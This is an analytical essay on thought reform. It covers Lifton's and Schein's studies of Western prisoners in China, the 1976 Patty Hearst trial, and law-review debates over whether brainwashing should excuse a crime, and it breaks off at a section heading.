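In a later chapter of *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton shifts his focus from the prisoners to their surroundings and lists eight features of what he calls ideological totalism. A totalist group claims to have the whole truth and demands a person's complete commitment. The examples below come from Vincent's imprisonment.

| Feature | What it means | Example |
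|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear and say, and as far as possible what they think | Cellmates wrote down Vincent's words and expressions for the officials |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage experiences that seem to come from a higher purpose | Officials presented the removal of his chains as the government's mercy |
| Demand for purity | Everything is pure or impure, and members must rid themselves of the impure | He had to search his past for "bourgeois" influences |
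| Cult of confession | Members must keep confessing, whether or not they have done anything | A week without confessing a wrong thought counted as resistance |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question and also claims to be scientifically exact | Marxist theory supplied the correct answer to every question |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases take the place of argument | Calling an opinion "imperialist" was enough to refute it |
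| Doctrine over person | Where a member's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the doctrine wins | Twenty years of treating patients became twenty years of spying |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist | He heard of men who were shot because they "resisted" |

Lifton meant the list as criteria for judging any environment, so that people who ask whether something is "just like brainwashing" can get a more careful answer. In a 1989 preface, he writes that people trying to get recruits out of cults had been using the chapter. He had also heard that cult leaders were studying it, apparently to argue that their own groups were different.

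The eight features describe what a group does to its members, not how well those methods work, so an observer could find all eight in a prison where nobody's beliefs changed.

### Schein's three stages

To explain how the attitudes themselves changed, Schein divided the process into stages, the first of which he called "unfreezing". Friends who share a person's beliefs and a settled idea of who he is ordinarily help hold those beliefs in place. The prison removed these supports. The guards called the prisoner by a number, cut him off from all outside news, and gave him about two minutes to run to the toilet and back. In some cells the men slept so close together that they all had to turn over at an agreed signal. Schein claimed that hunger and exhaustion, which don't teach anyone Marxism, make a person's present position so hard to bear that he starts looking for another one.

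In the second stage, "changing", the prisoner found a new position by identifying with somebody who already held it, usually a cellmate. At first he saw his cellmates as agents of the prison. Over time he realised that many of them took the government's promise of leniency seriously and were sincerely trying to reform, and he began to feel guilty about hating them. He tried to understand how they saw things, and once he did, he could see how his own past looked to them. When he started to confess in their terms, they became friendly, and his months of isolation ended.

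Schein thought that a group could do this much better than a single interrogator. With several cellmates, it was more likely that at least one would resemble the prisoner in background or personality. If he bluffed, at least one of them would probably see through it. They could also tell him immediately whether his latest attempt at a confession was on the right track. The lectures and study sessions had little effect on a Western prisoner until he began to re-examine himself in this way.

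The last stage, which Schein and colleagues call "refreezing", makes a change permanent. A new belief lasts if it fits with the person's other values and the people around him support it. In prison, the cellmates and officials provided the support, but a Westerner who went home usually lost it within days.

### After release

Fifteen of the 25 Westerners were openly confused when Lifton interviewed them. He classed the rest as "apparent converts" or "apparent resisters" because the views they expressed on arrival might not reflect everything they felt.

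Vincent was among the confused. One evening in Hong Kong he dined with a retired Chinese merchant, got the idea that his host was a Communist judge, recited his crimes and said he felt guilty. The next morning he wrote to his wife that the Communists had been cruel to make a criminal out of him, and at lunch with some Jesuits he denied everything. He told Lifton he was on one side when he felt safe and jumped to the other when he didn't.

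Small facts weakened Vincent's new beliefs. In prison he had been taught that his country was making no progress and was a colony of America, but in the harbour he saw one of its new air-conditioned steamers. He had expected to be unemployed and friendless, but his consulate sent a motorboat to meet him and gave him money and a room. Midway through the interviews, however, he began to miss the prison discussions, where people at least solved their problems, and complained that free people spent four hours talking about nothing. But by the last interviews he was angrier with the Communists than he had been on arrival.

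Lifton got follow-up information on 21 of the 25 and visited some of them in 1958. Father Vechten, a Dutch priest, said that he had begun to think in his old way again during a stop in Rome on his way home, and that he would have been a broken man if people had not received him so warmly. He was more opposed to Communism than before his arrest, but also more alert to guilt in general, and he was still ashamed of having cooperated without being tortured. When a colleague blamed his racket for a bad shot at table tennis, Vechten told him that a Chinese prison would teach him to recognise his own faults.

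Kallmann, a German merchant, sometimes condemned Chinese Communism and sometimes made excuses for it, but his habit of self-accusation had outlasted most of the doctrine. He held criticism and self-criticism sessions at home to teach his children democracy. One child confessed to sitting on the toilet for a long time to avoid drying the dishes. The children soon had too much homework to attend. Lifton found that not everyone returned to his old beliefs, and he gave a whole chapter to one who did not, Father Simon, whom he called "The Converted Jesuit".

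The Americans Schein interviewed also varied. He reports that some rejected their new views once they were home, several kept going back and forth, and several still believed they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. He doesn't give a number for any of these groups, but some of the changes had lasted the three to five years until his interviews.

Those who kept their new views had usually tied them to ethical principles, such as unselfishness, that Communism shares with other outlooks. Schein's account of refreezing would predict this, because these principles had other support in the person's life. But some of these people kept their views even when they met hostility in the United States, so they can't have needed support from the people around them.

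### Conversion or compliance?

One way to test Schein's theory is to compare prisoners with and without reformed cellmates. If men in solitary confinement had converted as often as men in group cells, cellmates would have mattered less than he thought. The evidence seems to favour him, since almost all the successful cases came from the Peking prison, which had skilled staff and made full use of the group cell. However, Schein also thought that prisoners were readier to trust their captors if they had seen only the good side of Communism, and he gives the orderly takeover of Peking as an example, so the Peking prisoners may have been partly persuaded before their arrest.

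The theory also fits any result too easily. Nobody can check Schein's requirement that the prisoner be disposed to change, because nobody had tested these people before their arrest. If a man resisted, one can say he lacked the disposition. Lifton's explanations have the same weakness. He traced Vincent's response to a lifetime of avoiding other people, which left an emotional void for the cell to fill. If Vincent had come out unmoved, the same history would have explained that just as well, because he had always prided himself on needing nobody. For a fair test, researchers would have to assess people before their imprisonment and predict which of them would change.

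Most prisoners seem to have complied rather than converted. Wolters notes that all 25 of Lifton's Westerners made incriminating confessions, some within days, but few seem to have kept the accompanying beliefs. Schein mentions that some in the wider group of released Westerners took back their confessions as soon as they were free. He estimates that perhaps no more than fifty of the several hundred Westerners the Chinese arrested went through the full process. Most of those fifty were not lastingly converted either.

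But compliance doesn't explain every case. The Americans who professed their guilt in Hong Kong could have denied it safely, and there is no evidence that they had been spies. A few never stopped believing they were guilty. Others seem to have believed it only for a while, which is more than compliance but less than conversion. If one of them had broken the law in his first week of freedom, while he still believed, he would have acted sincerely on beliefs that his captors had given him and that he would reject within a year.

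## The trial of Patty Hearst

In 1976 a federal jury in San Francisco heard a similar case. Patty Hearst was nineteen when a small revolutionary group kidnapped her. Ten weeks later she helped the group rob a bank, and for more than a year afterwards she spoke and wrote as one of its members. By the time of her trial she rejected everything it stood for. She testified that she had never shared her captors' beliefs and had acted out of fear the whole time, rather than claiming that they had changed her beliefs.

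### From kidnapping to arrest

Hearst belonged to a rich newspaper family, and her father was president of the *San Francisco Examiner*. On the evening of 4 February 1974, three armed members of the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA) burst into the Berkeley apartment she shared with her fiancé, Steven Weed. They carried her out and threw her into the trunk of a car.

Most of what is known about the next two months comes from Hearst herself. Famous Trials, a website of court documents, reprints a hearing at which the prosecutor, James Browning, read her affidavit back to her. In it she said the group kept her in a closet five or six feet long and about three feet wide, with her hands bound and her eyes covered. She couldn't eat for about ten days. For the first week nobody spoke to her except the leader, Donald DeFreeze, who called himself Cinque and brought a tape recorder into the closet.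 In mid-March her captors moved her to a San Francisco apartment, inside a garbage can in the trunk of a car, and put her in a second closet. Her lawyer later put her total time in the closets at 57 days. She also testified to physical and sexual abuse and long interrogations.

At the hearing she said DeFreeze had told her that the group's "war council" was thinking of killing her or keeping her. He later told her she could go home or stay, but she didn't believe him. In early April the authorities received a tape on which she announced that she had been offered her freedom and had chosen to stay and fight. She now called herself Tania. On another tape that month, which TIME's *Is Brainwashing an Excuse?* quotes, she called the idea that she had been brainwashed "ridiculous to the point of being beyond belief". She testified that the SLA wrote what she read on the tapes and that DeFreeze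 said she would die if she refused.

On 15 April the group robbed a branch of the Hibernia Bank in San Francisco and took $10,690. The bank's camera filmed Hearst holding a carbine, and she announced her name to the people inside. About a week later she said on tape that she had taken part voluntarily.

On 16 May she was waiting in a van outside Mel's Sporting Goods, near Los Angeles, while William and Emily Harris shopped. A clerk saw William Harris shoplifting and tried to arrest him. Hearst fired at the store, and both Harrises got away. The three stole another van that day and kidnapped its owner, a high school student, Thomas Matthews. The next day DeFreeze and every other SLA member Hearst knew, except the Harrises, died in a shootout with the Los Angeles police and the fire that followed.

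That summer Jack Scott, who wanted to write a book, drove her across the country to Pennsylvania. In September 1974 he drove her back as far as Las Vegas, where she rejoined the Harrises. The newspapers called the next twelve months her "missing year". FBI agents arrested her in San Francisco on 18 September 1975.

### What the defense pleaded

The trial opened on 4 February 1976, two years to the day after the kidnapping. The Hearsts had hired F. Lee Bailey, one of the most famous criminal lawyers in the country. He admitted that Patty Hearst had robbed the bank, and he did not plead insanity. Weeks before the trial, the defense had told the court that its case was simple: "somebody put a gun at my head and I did what they told me."

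Hearst's defense was duress. *United States v. Hearst* (1977), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in her case, specifies that the threat must leave the accused no opportunity to escape. Once Hearst had offered substantial evidence of duress, the government had to prove that she had not acted under it. This rule favored her more than the court's current model instruction, *5.7 Duress, Coercion, or Compulsion (Legal Excuse)*, which requires the jury to acquit only if it finds duress more likely than not.

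Duress might explain Hearst's part in the bank robbery, but it was a much less natural explanation for the seventeen months that followed, so the defense also argued that her captors had coerced her psychologically. Arens (1983), in *Psychiatric Credibility in the Patricia Hearst Case*, argued that the two claims were irreconcilable. Duress assumes a reasonable person who sees the danger correctly and judges that committing the crime is the only way out, as a clerk might when opening a safe for a gunman. To show coercive persuasion, in Arens's account, the defense had to portray Hearst as a person with perceptions so badly impaired that she had retreated into fantasy. He thought the defense lost because of this conflict, not because of the jury's opinion of the psychiatrists.

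The claims aren't strictly contradictory, because a confused person can still understand a threat. Bailey might have argued that threats explained the April robbery and a damaged mind explained her behaviour in the months after it. But the SLA had confined her in closets before the robbery, so any damage this did was already there when she walked into the bank. He also told the jurors that every one of them would have joined the raid if the SLA had ordered it. If that was true, it is unclear why the jurors needed three psychiatrists to explain her behaviour.

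Arens's description also differs from Schein's, in which a coercively persuaded prisoner stays sane and may reason well from the beliefs he has acquired. Schein's account would have caused Hearst a different problem, because someone who robs a bank out of belief in the revolution isn't doing it to save her life. Hearst also testified that she had not been converted, so Bailey could hardly argue that she had.

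### Why the psychiatrists could testify

The government tried to keep the psychiatrists from testifying. Its argument depended on the difference between general and specific intent. A man who deliberately breaks a shop window has general intent, and he also has specific intent if he does it in order to steal. Courts had held that bank robbery requires only general intent. The prosecutors reasoned that evidence of a weakened mind could at most disprove specific intent, so it was irrelevant in this trial.

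On 26 February 1976, the trial judge, Oliver Carter, rejected the government's objection to the expert testimony in *United States v. Hearst* (Carter, 1976). He accepted the government's premise about intent, but noted that the defense was offering the testimony for another purpose. It wanted to explain how kidnapping, long confinement and abuse, which most jurors have never experienced, may have affected Hearst's state of mind, so far as this bore on duress. Carter also described the experts' question as whether her treatment "could have deprived her of the requisite general intent".

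This phrase is the closest any ruling in the case came to recognizing a brainwashing defense. If captivity can remove even general intent, a captive might be innocent even when she faces no immediate threat. But Carter was deciding only what the jury could hear, and he left the jurors free to use the testimony as they liked or disregard it.

### The five experts

Louis Jolyon West, the chairman of psychiatry at UCLA, had studied 59 Air Force officers captured in Korea. Before West became a defense witness, Carter had appointed him in September 1975 to help determine whether Hearst was fit to stand trial. West interviewed her for 23 hours and wrote a long report with the psychologist Margaret Singer. In TIME's *Battle over Patty's Mind*, he calls her case a classic example of coercive persuasion in which she had to "be accepted" by the SLA or be killed. He believed that she was telling the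 truth and that her captors' influence had left her no choice about the robbery.

On cross-examination, prosecutor David Bancroft got West to acknowledge that he sometimes found it significant when Hearst complained about how the SLA had treated her, and sometimes when she didn't. Bancroft repeated this back to him incredulously. His objection was fair, because a theory that counts both complaints and silence as evidence is very hard to refute.

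Martin Orne, of the University of Pennsylvania, specialised in detecting whether a subject is deceiving the examiner. He tried to lead Hearst into giving inaccurate answers to please him, as someone who was pretending might do, and concluded that she "simply did not lie". Bancroft objected strenuously, and Carter told the jurors that they alone had to decide whether she was truthful. Orne also testified that she had been "dissociated" from reality and was suffering from a neurosis that he had otherwise seen only in returning prisoners of war. TIME reports that he admitted she might have been deceiving him, but thought the data showed "unequivocally that she was not simulating". Even if he was right, he had established only that she was honest with him after her arrest, and she might still have misremembered her state of mind in the bank.

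Lifton, whose interviews in Hong Kong had made him an authority on thought reform, examined Hearst in January 1976. He found that she was ashamed of what she had done and felt she should have been stronger, a common reaction in survivors. He thought she had been worse off in some ways than the prisoners of war he had studied, since none had been blindfolded for as long and all had lived in larger cells. He also considered her less prepared because she was "not yet formed as an adult". According to TIME, he testified that sufficiently determined captors "can break down anyone".

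Lifton's own interviews supported this if breaking down means compliance, which was enough for a plea of duress, but much less if it means conversion.

The first government expert was Harry Kozol, who directed a Massachusetts treatment center for sexually dangerous offenders. He had begun to examine Hearst in jail on 7 January, but one of her lawyers cut the interview short and accused him of behaving unprofessionally. Carter found that the defense had not shown this and ordered her to see him again. Kozol testified that she robbed the bank as "an act of her own free will". He thought she had been a rebel in search of a cause even before the kidnapping. Her past offered some support for this, since she had attended five schools in six years and one had expelled her for telling a nun to go to hell. Her father, however, described her as strong-willed and fun to be with.

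Kozol's evidence doesn't distinguish a willing recruit from a converted captive as well as he seems to have thought. Schein held that prisoners converted only if they were already disposed to change. An unhappy rebel might have joined the SLA freely, or she might have been the sort of captive it could convert.

The other government expert was Joel Fort, a San Francisco physician with some psychiatric training who had appeared in about 270 criminal cases. He testified that Hearst robbed the bank "as a voluntary member of the SLA" and was not in fear of her life. Before he took the stand, he had sent journalists a list of questions to ask about expert witnesses, which Famous Trials reprints. They included how the expert weighed tapes and investigative reports against what a defendant said, and how hundreds of hours with doctors and lawyers might affect a defendant's story. He also made up a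 defense called "mind dirtying", based on "Canadian sailors in Japan 30 years ago", and asked how it could apply to Americans now. Bailey called Fort a psychopath and a habitual liar in his closing speech, and produced a psychiatrist who said Fort had a reputation for being untrustworthy.

Hearst's lawyers complained on appeal that Kozol and Fort had given opinions on the question the jury had to decide. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that her own experts had done the same, and that the rules of evidence allowed it.

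### Her conduct when no captor was near

Browning advised the jurors not to place too much weight on any of the psychiatrists, including his own. He wanted them to decide on the facts. According to TIME's *The Verdict on Patty*, he called Hearst's reaction at Mel's the most important circumstantial evidence in the case. She had been alone in the van, across a wide street from people who she said terrified her. A store clerk was holding one of them down, and Hearst could have left.

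She agreed with most of this when Browning questioned her at the hearing. She said the SLA had held classes every day on what to do in such an emergency, and when it happened, "I didn't even think. I just did it." She added that if the Harrises had escaped without her help, they would have killed her. In his closing speech Browning replied that she had fired one gun, dropped it, picked it up and emptied it, and then fired another. This is weaker evidence against her than he suggested, because military drill is meant to produce such sequences. But drill can't explain why she stayed with the Harrises afterwards. Matthews testified that both Harrises were outside his van for a time later that day, and that she neither ran nor gave him a message.

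Hearst had other opportunities to leave. She and Jack Scott were unarmed on both drives across the country, and the Harrises weren't with them. On the way back she stopped at motels with him. When Browning asked why she hadn't left, she answered, "Where would I have gone?" She then agreed that Scott wouldn't have stopped her if she'd had somewhere to go. By the time of her arrest she was living with Wendy Yoshimura in a house some distance from the Harrises. She said she still couldn't go to the police, because either the Harrises or the FBI would kill her.

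This fear had some basis. Her captors had told her that the FBI wanted her dead, she knew how DeFreeze and the others had died, and Attorney General William Saxbe had called her a common criminal. But the fear fits duress badly, because staying with criminals out of fear of the police is different from robbing a bank because the robbers will shoot you if you don't.

Hearst's lawyers argued on appeal that the jury should not have heard about the Los Angeles shooting. They said it was nothing like the bank robbery, and that she might have acted under duress in April but willingly in May, because by then the robbery had made her an outlaw. The Ninth Circuit answered that the two crimes didn't have to be similar, because the evidence was relevant to her state of mind, and it called the outlaw theory "highly speculative".

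The theory deserved a bit more credit than this. People in Chinese prisons had begun by complying and ended by believing, and Hearst could have changed in the same way between her confinement in the closet and the shooting from the van at Mel's. Her main difficulty was that she had ruled this out herself by swearing that she was still acting from fear during the shooting.

Other evidence suggested that the SLA had trusted her. Its members divided the stolen money nine ways, and Hearst got a full share, a little under $1,200. They let her stand guard at night with a carbine. A witness had seen her carrying at least two clips of ammunition at the bank. When the police arrested her, she had in her purse a small stone monkey that the prosecution said was a present from William Wolfe, an SLA member who died in Los Angeles. On a tape recorded after his death, she had mourned him as a lover, but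 she testified that she couldn't stand him.

The jury also heard Hearst's own words, because Carter refused to suppress the tapes and the papers the police had found in the Harrises' apartment, including a long autobiographical "interview" with Tania. Browning asked the jurors to read it and decide for themselves whether the Harrises had forced her to write such things. Hearst said they had, though she admitted she had given them accurate details about her family and couldn't explain why. The defense wanted Singer to testify that, judging by the style, Hearst had not composed the messages on the tapes. Carter wouldn't allow it, because the government didn't dispute that others had written the scripts and because he thought the question was whether she meant what she said.

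Hearst's silence about the missing year may have done her defense the most harm. She told the jury about her life up to Las Vegas, then skipped to her arrest. Browning had notes about banks with her handwriting or fingerprints on them, and he claimed she had been planning more robberies. When he asked about the gap, she refused to answer 42 times on Bailey's advice, citing her Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Carter ruled that she had given up this right by testifying that she was a captive for the whole period. He had told the lawyers the opposite at the earlier hearing, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that he had been wrong about the law then. It still upheld his later ruling because it thought she would have testified either way. "I can't think of anything that hurt her more," Bailey said of the refusals and the bank papers, according to TIME.

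This evidence shows that Hearst was doing more than following orders at gunpoint. It can't show whether she joined the SLA freely or came to believe in it because of what it did to her in the closets, since a willing recruit and a coerced convert would both have fired at Mel's. Under the law of duress, the jury didn't need to decide which she was.

### After the arrest

Two days after the arrest, a childhood friend, Patricia Tobin, visited her in jail. The jail recorded their conversation, which took place over an intercom. Hearst said that she was angry at being caught and that her outlook was now that of "a revolutionary feminist". According to TIME, she added, "My politics are real different from way back when."

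By January Hearst was telling Lifton how ashamed she was. In February she testified that the political claims in the Tania interview were false and that the Harrises had forced her to make them. She had returned to something like her earlier outlook in about four months.

Hearst said her conversation with Tobin was also a result of fear, since Emily Harris was in the next cell. A more cynical explanation is that she still believed in the revolution in September and gave it up when she saw the consequences. She faced up to 35 years in prison, and by the trial her lawyers and doctors had spent a lot of time with her.

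A third possibility is that she had partly believed and stopped once she was away from the group, as several of the Americans released from China had. This would explain both the shots at Mel's and the shame in January. Some of her testimony would then be untrue, but she wasn't necessarily lying, since she may have reconstructed her past as Lifton's released prisoners did. This seems the most likely of the three, but her change of heart was so useful to her defense that the cynical explanation remains possible.

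### The instructions and the verdict

Carter told the jurors that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Hearst had taken part intentionally. Duress could excuse her, but only if the compulsion was "present and immediate". TIME quotes him as requiring a well-founded fear of death or bodily injury "with no possible escape".

There is no sign that Bailey asked for a jury instruction on brainwashing. If Carter had refused one, the refusal would have been an obvious ground of appeal, but the appeal was about evidence and the Fifth Amendment. Bailey also had tactical reasons not to ask. When the FBI caught Hearst, Justice Department officials knew of no federal case in which a brainwashing defense had succeeded, according to TIME's *WAS SHE BRAINWASHED?*. Duress at least rested on settled law.

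On 20 March 1976, after twelve hours of deliberation, a jury of seven women and five men convicted Hearst of armed bank robbery and of using a firearm to commit a felony. TIME reports that Carter thought the verdict "well within the evidence".

In a letter that June to the *New York Review of Books*, West complained that the prosecution had kept his report from the jury, along with recordings of his interviews that he thought showed Hearst's "total absence of criminal intent". Carter had excluded one recording, nearly two hours long, as repetitive, but he had been willing to let the defense use extracts, so West's complaint is weaker than it sounds. Bancroft answered in October that a psychiatrist should treat an adverse verdict as a sign that he may have been wrong. The novelist Diane Johnson, whose essay had started the exchange, replied that an expert has no reason to change his mind because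 a jury didn't believe him. Bancroft and Johnson were both partly right. The jurors had watched Hearst testify and were well placed to judge whether she was lying, but their verdict is poor evidence about how two months in a closet affects a person's beliefs.

### Appeal and release

Carter first imposed the maximum of 35 years, pending a psychiatric evaluation. The final sentence was seven years on one count and two on the other, to run at the same time. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 1977, remarking that the case presented "no novel issues". It denied a rehearing in January 1978, calling duress her "sole defense" in its order, *United States v. Hearst* (1978). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April.

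Hearst then hired new lawyers, who filed a motion asking the trial court to set her sentence aside. In *United States v. Hearst*, they argued that publicity had made a fair jury impossible, that the Tobin tape should not have been admitted as evidence, and that Bailey had represented her badly. They did not argue that the court should have recognised a defense of brainwashing.

President Jimmy Carter commuted Hearst's sentence on 1 February 1979, after she had served less than two years, according to Crime+Investigation. President Clinton pardoned her in January 2001. Clemency of this kind doesn't overturn a verdict or settle a point of law.

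The jurors convicted Hearst, rejecting her claim that she robbed the Hibernia Bank under duress. They gave no reasons. Some may have thought she was lying about her fear, and others may have believed she was afraid but thought she had a way out. Nobody asked them to decide whether a person who sincerely adopts her kidnappers' beliefs should be held responsible for crimes she commits because of them. No court ruled on that question in her case, and it was still open when Delgado (1978) proposed a defense for such people in *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind*.

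## Proposals for a brainwashing defense and their reception in court

Richard Delgado, an American law professor, argued that a captive who robs a bank because her captors have changed her beliefs should have a defense, even if nobody is threatening her during the robbery and she intends to commit it. Courts have not accepted this defense, and critics found serious faults in his argument, but scholars have kept looking for a better version.

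### An intent that belongs to someone else

Delgado first had to show that the existing defenses don't cover such a person. Duress, the most obvious one, may not apply because captors usually make their threats at the start, while the captive may commit the crime long afterwards. Emory (2010) repeats this point of Delgado's in *Losing Your Head in the Washer*, a law review note that draws heavily on his article. Suppose guards starve and threaten a prisoner in January, and in June he robs a bank because he now believes that banks are the enemy of the people. By June he is under no threat, he isn't insane and he fully intends the robbery, so none of the usual defenses applies.

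Delgado proposed that the court also ask where the intent came from. He called the prisoner's intent a "superimposed" *mens rea*. He argued that the captors formed the intent to rob banks and put it into the prisoner, so it isn't the prisoner's own and he shouldn't be blamed for acting on it.

Criminal law already moves blame from one person to another in some cases. If a doctor gives a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine, the doctor is the murderer and the nurse is innocent. The nurse doesn't intend to kill anybody, but the man in June does intend to rob the bank. Delgado therefore needed the stronger claim that an intention can guide what a person does without being his own.

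Entrapment is a closer precedent, because the accused goes free even though he intended the crime. The defense applies when a government agent talked him into a crime he wasn't otherwise disposed to commit. However, Delgado himself, in *Rotten Social Background* (1985), classed entrapment with diplomatic immunity and other defenses that rest on public policy rather than on whether the accused is to blame.

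Delgado also offered criteria for deciding when a captor's intent has replaced the captive's. His definition of coercive persuasion, which Emory quotes, requires a forcible process meant to make someone give up political, religious or social beliefs for a rigid system that the indoctrinator imposes. The means are isolation, physical depletion, assertions of authority, manipulation of guilt, peer pressure and cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. The criminal intent must then come from the imposed system. Delgado accepted that a defendant might feel the decision was hers and testify that she had acted of her own free will, so her testimony on this point doesn't settle the matter.

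Delgado expected two objections from psychology. The first was that scientists disagreed about thought reform. He replied that courts had adopted the insanity defense long before scientists had an accepted model of insanity. The second was that no amount of pressure can turn a law-abiding person into a criminal unless he was already inclined to crime. Delgado answered that the experts who knew thought reform best believed virtually anyone could be induced to commit crimes in a totally controlled environment. The prison studies support this for people who merely complied, but Delgado's defense is for people who converted, and they were rare.

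Patty Hearst would have passed some parts of this test and had trouble with others. The SLA certainly used force, isolation and hunger, but it is less clear that it had a programme for changing her beliefs. *Patty Hearst Reconsidered* (Ferzan, 2018) relies on a history of the case by the journalist Jeffrey Toobin, who thought the group was too disorganised to indoctrinate anyone and didn't expect to keep her for long. In his account, its members liked to talk and she had to listen. A court would also have to decide whether the SLA gave Hearst her new beliefs or whether, as the prosecution's expert Harry Kozol thought, she was already a rebel looking for a cause.

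The bigger difficulty is that Hearst swore she had never believed any of it. To use Delgado's defense, she would have had to drop duress and tell the jury that she robbed the bank as a sincere revolutionary. The tapes that badly hurt her at trial would then have been some of her best evidence.

### Dressler's objection

Joshua Dressler, another law professor, replied in the same volume of the *Minnesota Law Review* with *Professor Delgado's Brainwashing Defense* (Dressler, 1979). He objected that a converted defendant meets the ordinary conditions for blame, since she intends the crime, knows what she is doing, and can choose otherwise. Delgado would excuse her only because somebody else caused the beliefs she acted on, and Dressler thought this reason covered both too many people and too few.

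In one of the examples Ferzan summarises, a man indoctrinated into caring about the environment goes on to kill polluters. It seems wrong to acquit him because of how he came to care, so the defense covers too much. It also covers too little, because poverty or childhood abuse can shape a person's beliefs and desires at least as deeply as a captor can. If a thief converted by captors goes free, a thief whose parents beat him for ten years could fairly ask why he has to go to prison.

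Both examples rest on Dressler's more basic claim that a cause isn't an excuse. Nobody chooses the genes, parents and schools that produce their character. If a defendant could escape blame by showing that outside forces gave her the character she acted on, every defendant could do the same. Dressler warns in the subtitle against "courting a determinist legal system." Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including people's choices. Courts can apply criminal law without settling whether this is true, because they consider what a person chose and whether she was able to choose, not how she became someone who would make that choice.

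Ferzan makes the same point with Angela DeAngelis, an SLA member who died in the Los Angeles fire. She had been a good student and head cheerleader in the New Jersey suburbs. At college she learned from a magazine that friends of her father's were in the Mafia. She took up political street theatre and moved to San Francisco. Ferzan asks why DeAngelis's beliefs were any more her own than Hearst's.

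Delgado published "A Response to Professor Dressler" in the same issue. In 1985 he wrote at length about the hardest of Dressler's cases, "rotten social background", a trial judge's phrase for severe poverty and neglect. Delgado noted that no jurisdiction recognised it as a defense and argued that courts should consider doing so.

The 1985 article answers the charge that the defense covers too few people, because Delgado was willing to consider excusing the others as well. It also partly answers the point about causes. He claimed that a cause excuses only when it lies beyond a person's control and "irresistibly" inclines him to act as he does. But this standard would exclude many of the people he wanted to help. A convert who spends a week planning a robbery and calls it off when she sees a police car is not irresistibly inclined to commit it. His answer also doesn't explain how to treat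 the man who kills polluters, and extending the excuse to poverty strengthens Dressler's worry about where the excuses will end.

Delgado could have replied more narrowly that when captors implant an intention, there is someone else to punish for the crime, and the captive is a victim of their earlier crime against her. Neither is usually true of a person who grew up poor. This is a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that the captive is blameless, since two people can both be fully to blame for one robbery.

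### Reasons to excuse anyone

Dressler's objection raises the question of why the law excuses anyone. Alldridge (1984), in *Brainwashing as a Criminal Law Defence*, argues that each of three common theories of excuses would cover brainwashing.

On the first, punishment is pointless when the threat of it can't deter. The defendant would have to prove that no threat of prison could have influenced her. A convert who expects to die for the revolution might be able to prove this, but so might a fanatic who reached the same views through reading. Punishing the convert may also deter other people, including anyone who might otherwise have joined the SLA expecting to plead brainwashing later.

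The second theory is that people deserve punishment only for voluntary acts. Under this theory, a defendant would have to show that her captors had left her no real choice about the crime. But a convert's conduct looks fully voluntary, since she picks the bank, watches the guards and adjusts the plan as conditions change. Her captors may have left her no choice about her beliefs, which again raises Dressler's question of whether that is enough to excuse her.

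According to the third, an excuse is something that stops us from inferring a bad character from a bad act. If a man punches someone after his drink has been spiked, we learn little about his character from the punch. A brainwashed defendant would have to prove that the crime was out of keeping with her character before her captivity. That earlier character clearly matters if she has since returned to it, but at the time of the robbery she had a different character, and the robbery was fully in keeping with it.

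Alldridge claimed that psychological evidence established beyond doubt both brainwashing and its causal link to illegal acts. This claim is much too strong, given how few prisoners Schein and Lifton interviewed and how seldom the new beliefs lasted.

### Whether the same person committed the crime

Alldridge also suggests that a brainwashed person shouldn't be regarded as the same person who later returns to normal, which is the subject of Ferzan's article. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. One common answer is that a woman of forty is the same person as a certain girl of ten because an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs, desires and character traits connects them. If captors break that chain, perhaps they have put a new person in the old one's body.

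Ferzan points out that the identity argument helps only a defendant who is no longer the person who committed the crime. If Hearst had become Tania and stayed Tania for the rest of her life, the person on trial would be Tania, who did rob the bank. The court would then face Dressler's question of whether Tania is responsible for acting on a character she never chose. To use the identity argument, the defendant would have to prove that her captors had broken her psychological continuity and that she had since become her earlier self again, or at least somebody other than the robber.

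Hearst could have offered some evidence of both, since she called herself a revolutionary in September 1975 and by January was ashamed of what she had done. But she also remembered robbing the bank, and as Tania she had given accurate details about her family. On a psychological view, these memories are a good reason to think she was the same person throughout.

The argument doesn't depend on coercion, either. A burglar who finds religion in prison may differ from his former self more than Hearst differed from Tania, yet few people would say that the prison is now holding the wrong man. Ferzan mentions other odd results. Hearst's captors might count as having killed her, although her body was still alive. Her mother did say, after the Tania tape, that she thought they had killed Patty. And if changing enough ends a person's life, someone who sets out to change that much might count as attempting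 suicide. Ferzan agrees with philosophers who say that we may need different ideas of identity for different purposes, so these problems don't rule out every identity defense. But supporters of such a defense need to explain why we should use a stricter idea of identity for punishment than for family relationships.

### Brainwashing as a kind of insanity

Emory argues for a complete defense, which would lead to acquittal and, if necessary, treatment in an institution. She would add it to the insanity provision of the Model Penal Code, a template on which many states have drawn. A defendant would have to prove that because of a mental disease or defect she lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that her conduct was wrong, that an indoctrinator had caused the disease or defect by substantially impairing her mind, and that she was acting to further the indoctrinator's goals.

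This avoids the difficulty with duress, because it doesn't matter when the coercion took place as long as its effects lasted until the crime. It is harder to say whether brainwashing is a mental disease. Emory compares several definitions and thinks brainwashing would qualify under the one in *McDonald v. United States*, a 1962 federal appeals decision, which included any abnormal condition that substantially affects mental or emotional processes and substantially impairs control of behavior. She thinks it probably wouldn't qualify under the American Psychiatric Association's definition, which requires a severe condition that grossly impairs a person's understanding of reality. She prefers the broader definition because insanity is a legal concept.

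A worse problem is that Emory's proposal uses "wrong" in two senses. She says that a brainwashed person knows what he is doing but thinks it is right, which is also true of many political criminals. Such a person is mistaken about morality. But she also says that an insanity acquittal should require the defendant to be unaware that his conduct was *legally* wrong. The SLA's members knew that the law forbids bank robbery, since they carried guns and hid from the police afterwards. A sincere convert to their cause would know this too, and so would fail Emory's test.

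If she allowed moral mistakes to count instead, psychiatrists would have to decide which political and religious beliefs were symptoms. *Between Belief and Delusion*, an article on cult members and the insanity plea, explains that they have little guidance. Under the standard American manual of mental disorders, they should consider a person's cultural and religious background when diagnosing a delusion, but it is unclear whether belonging to a cult counts as part of that background.

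### A fair chance to know better

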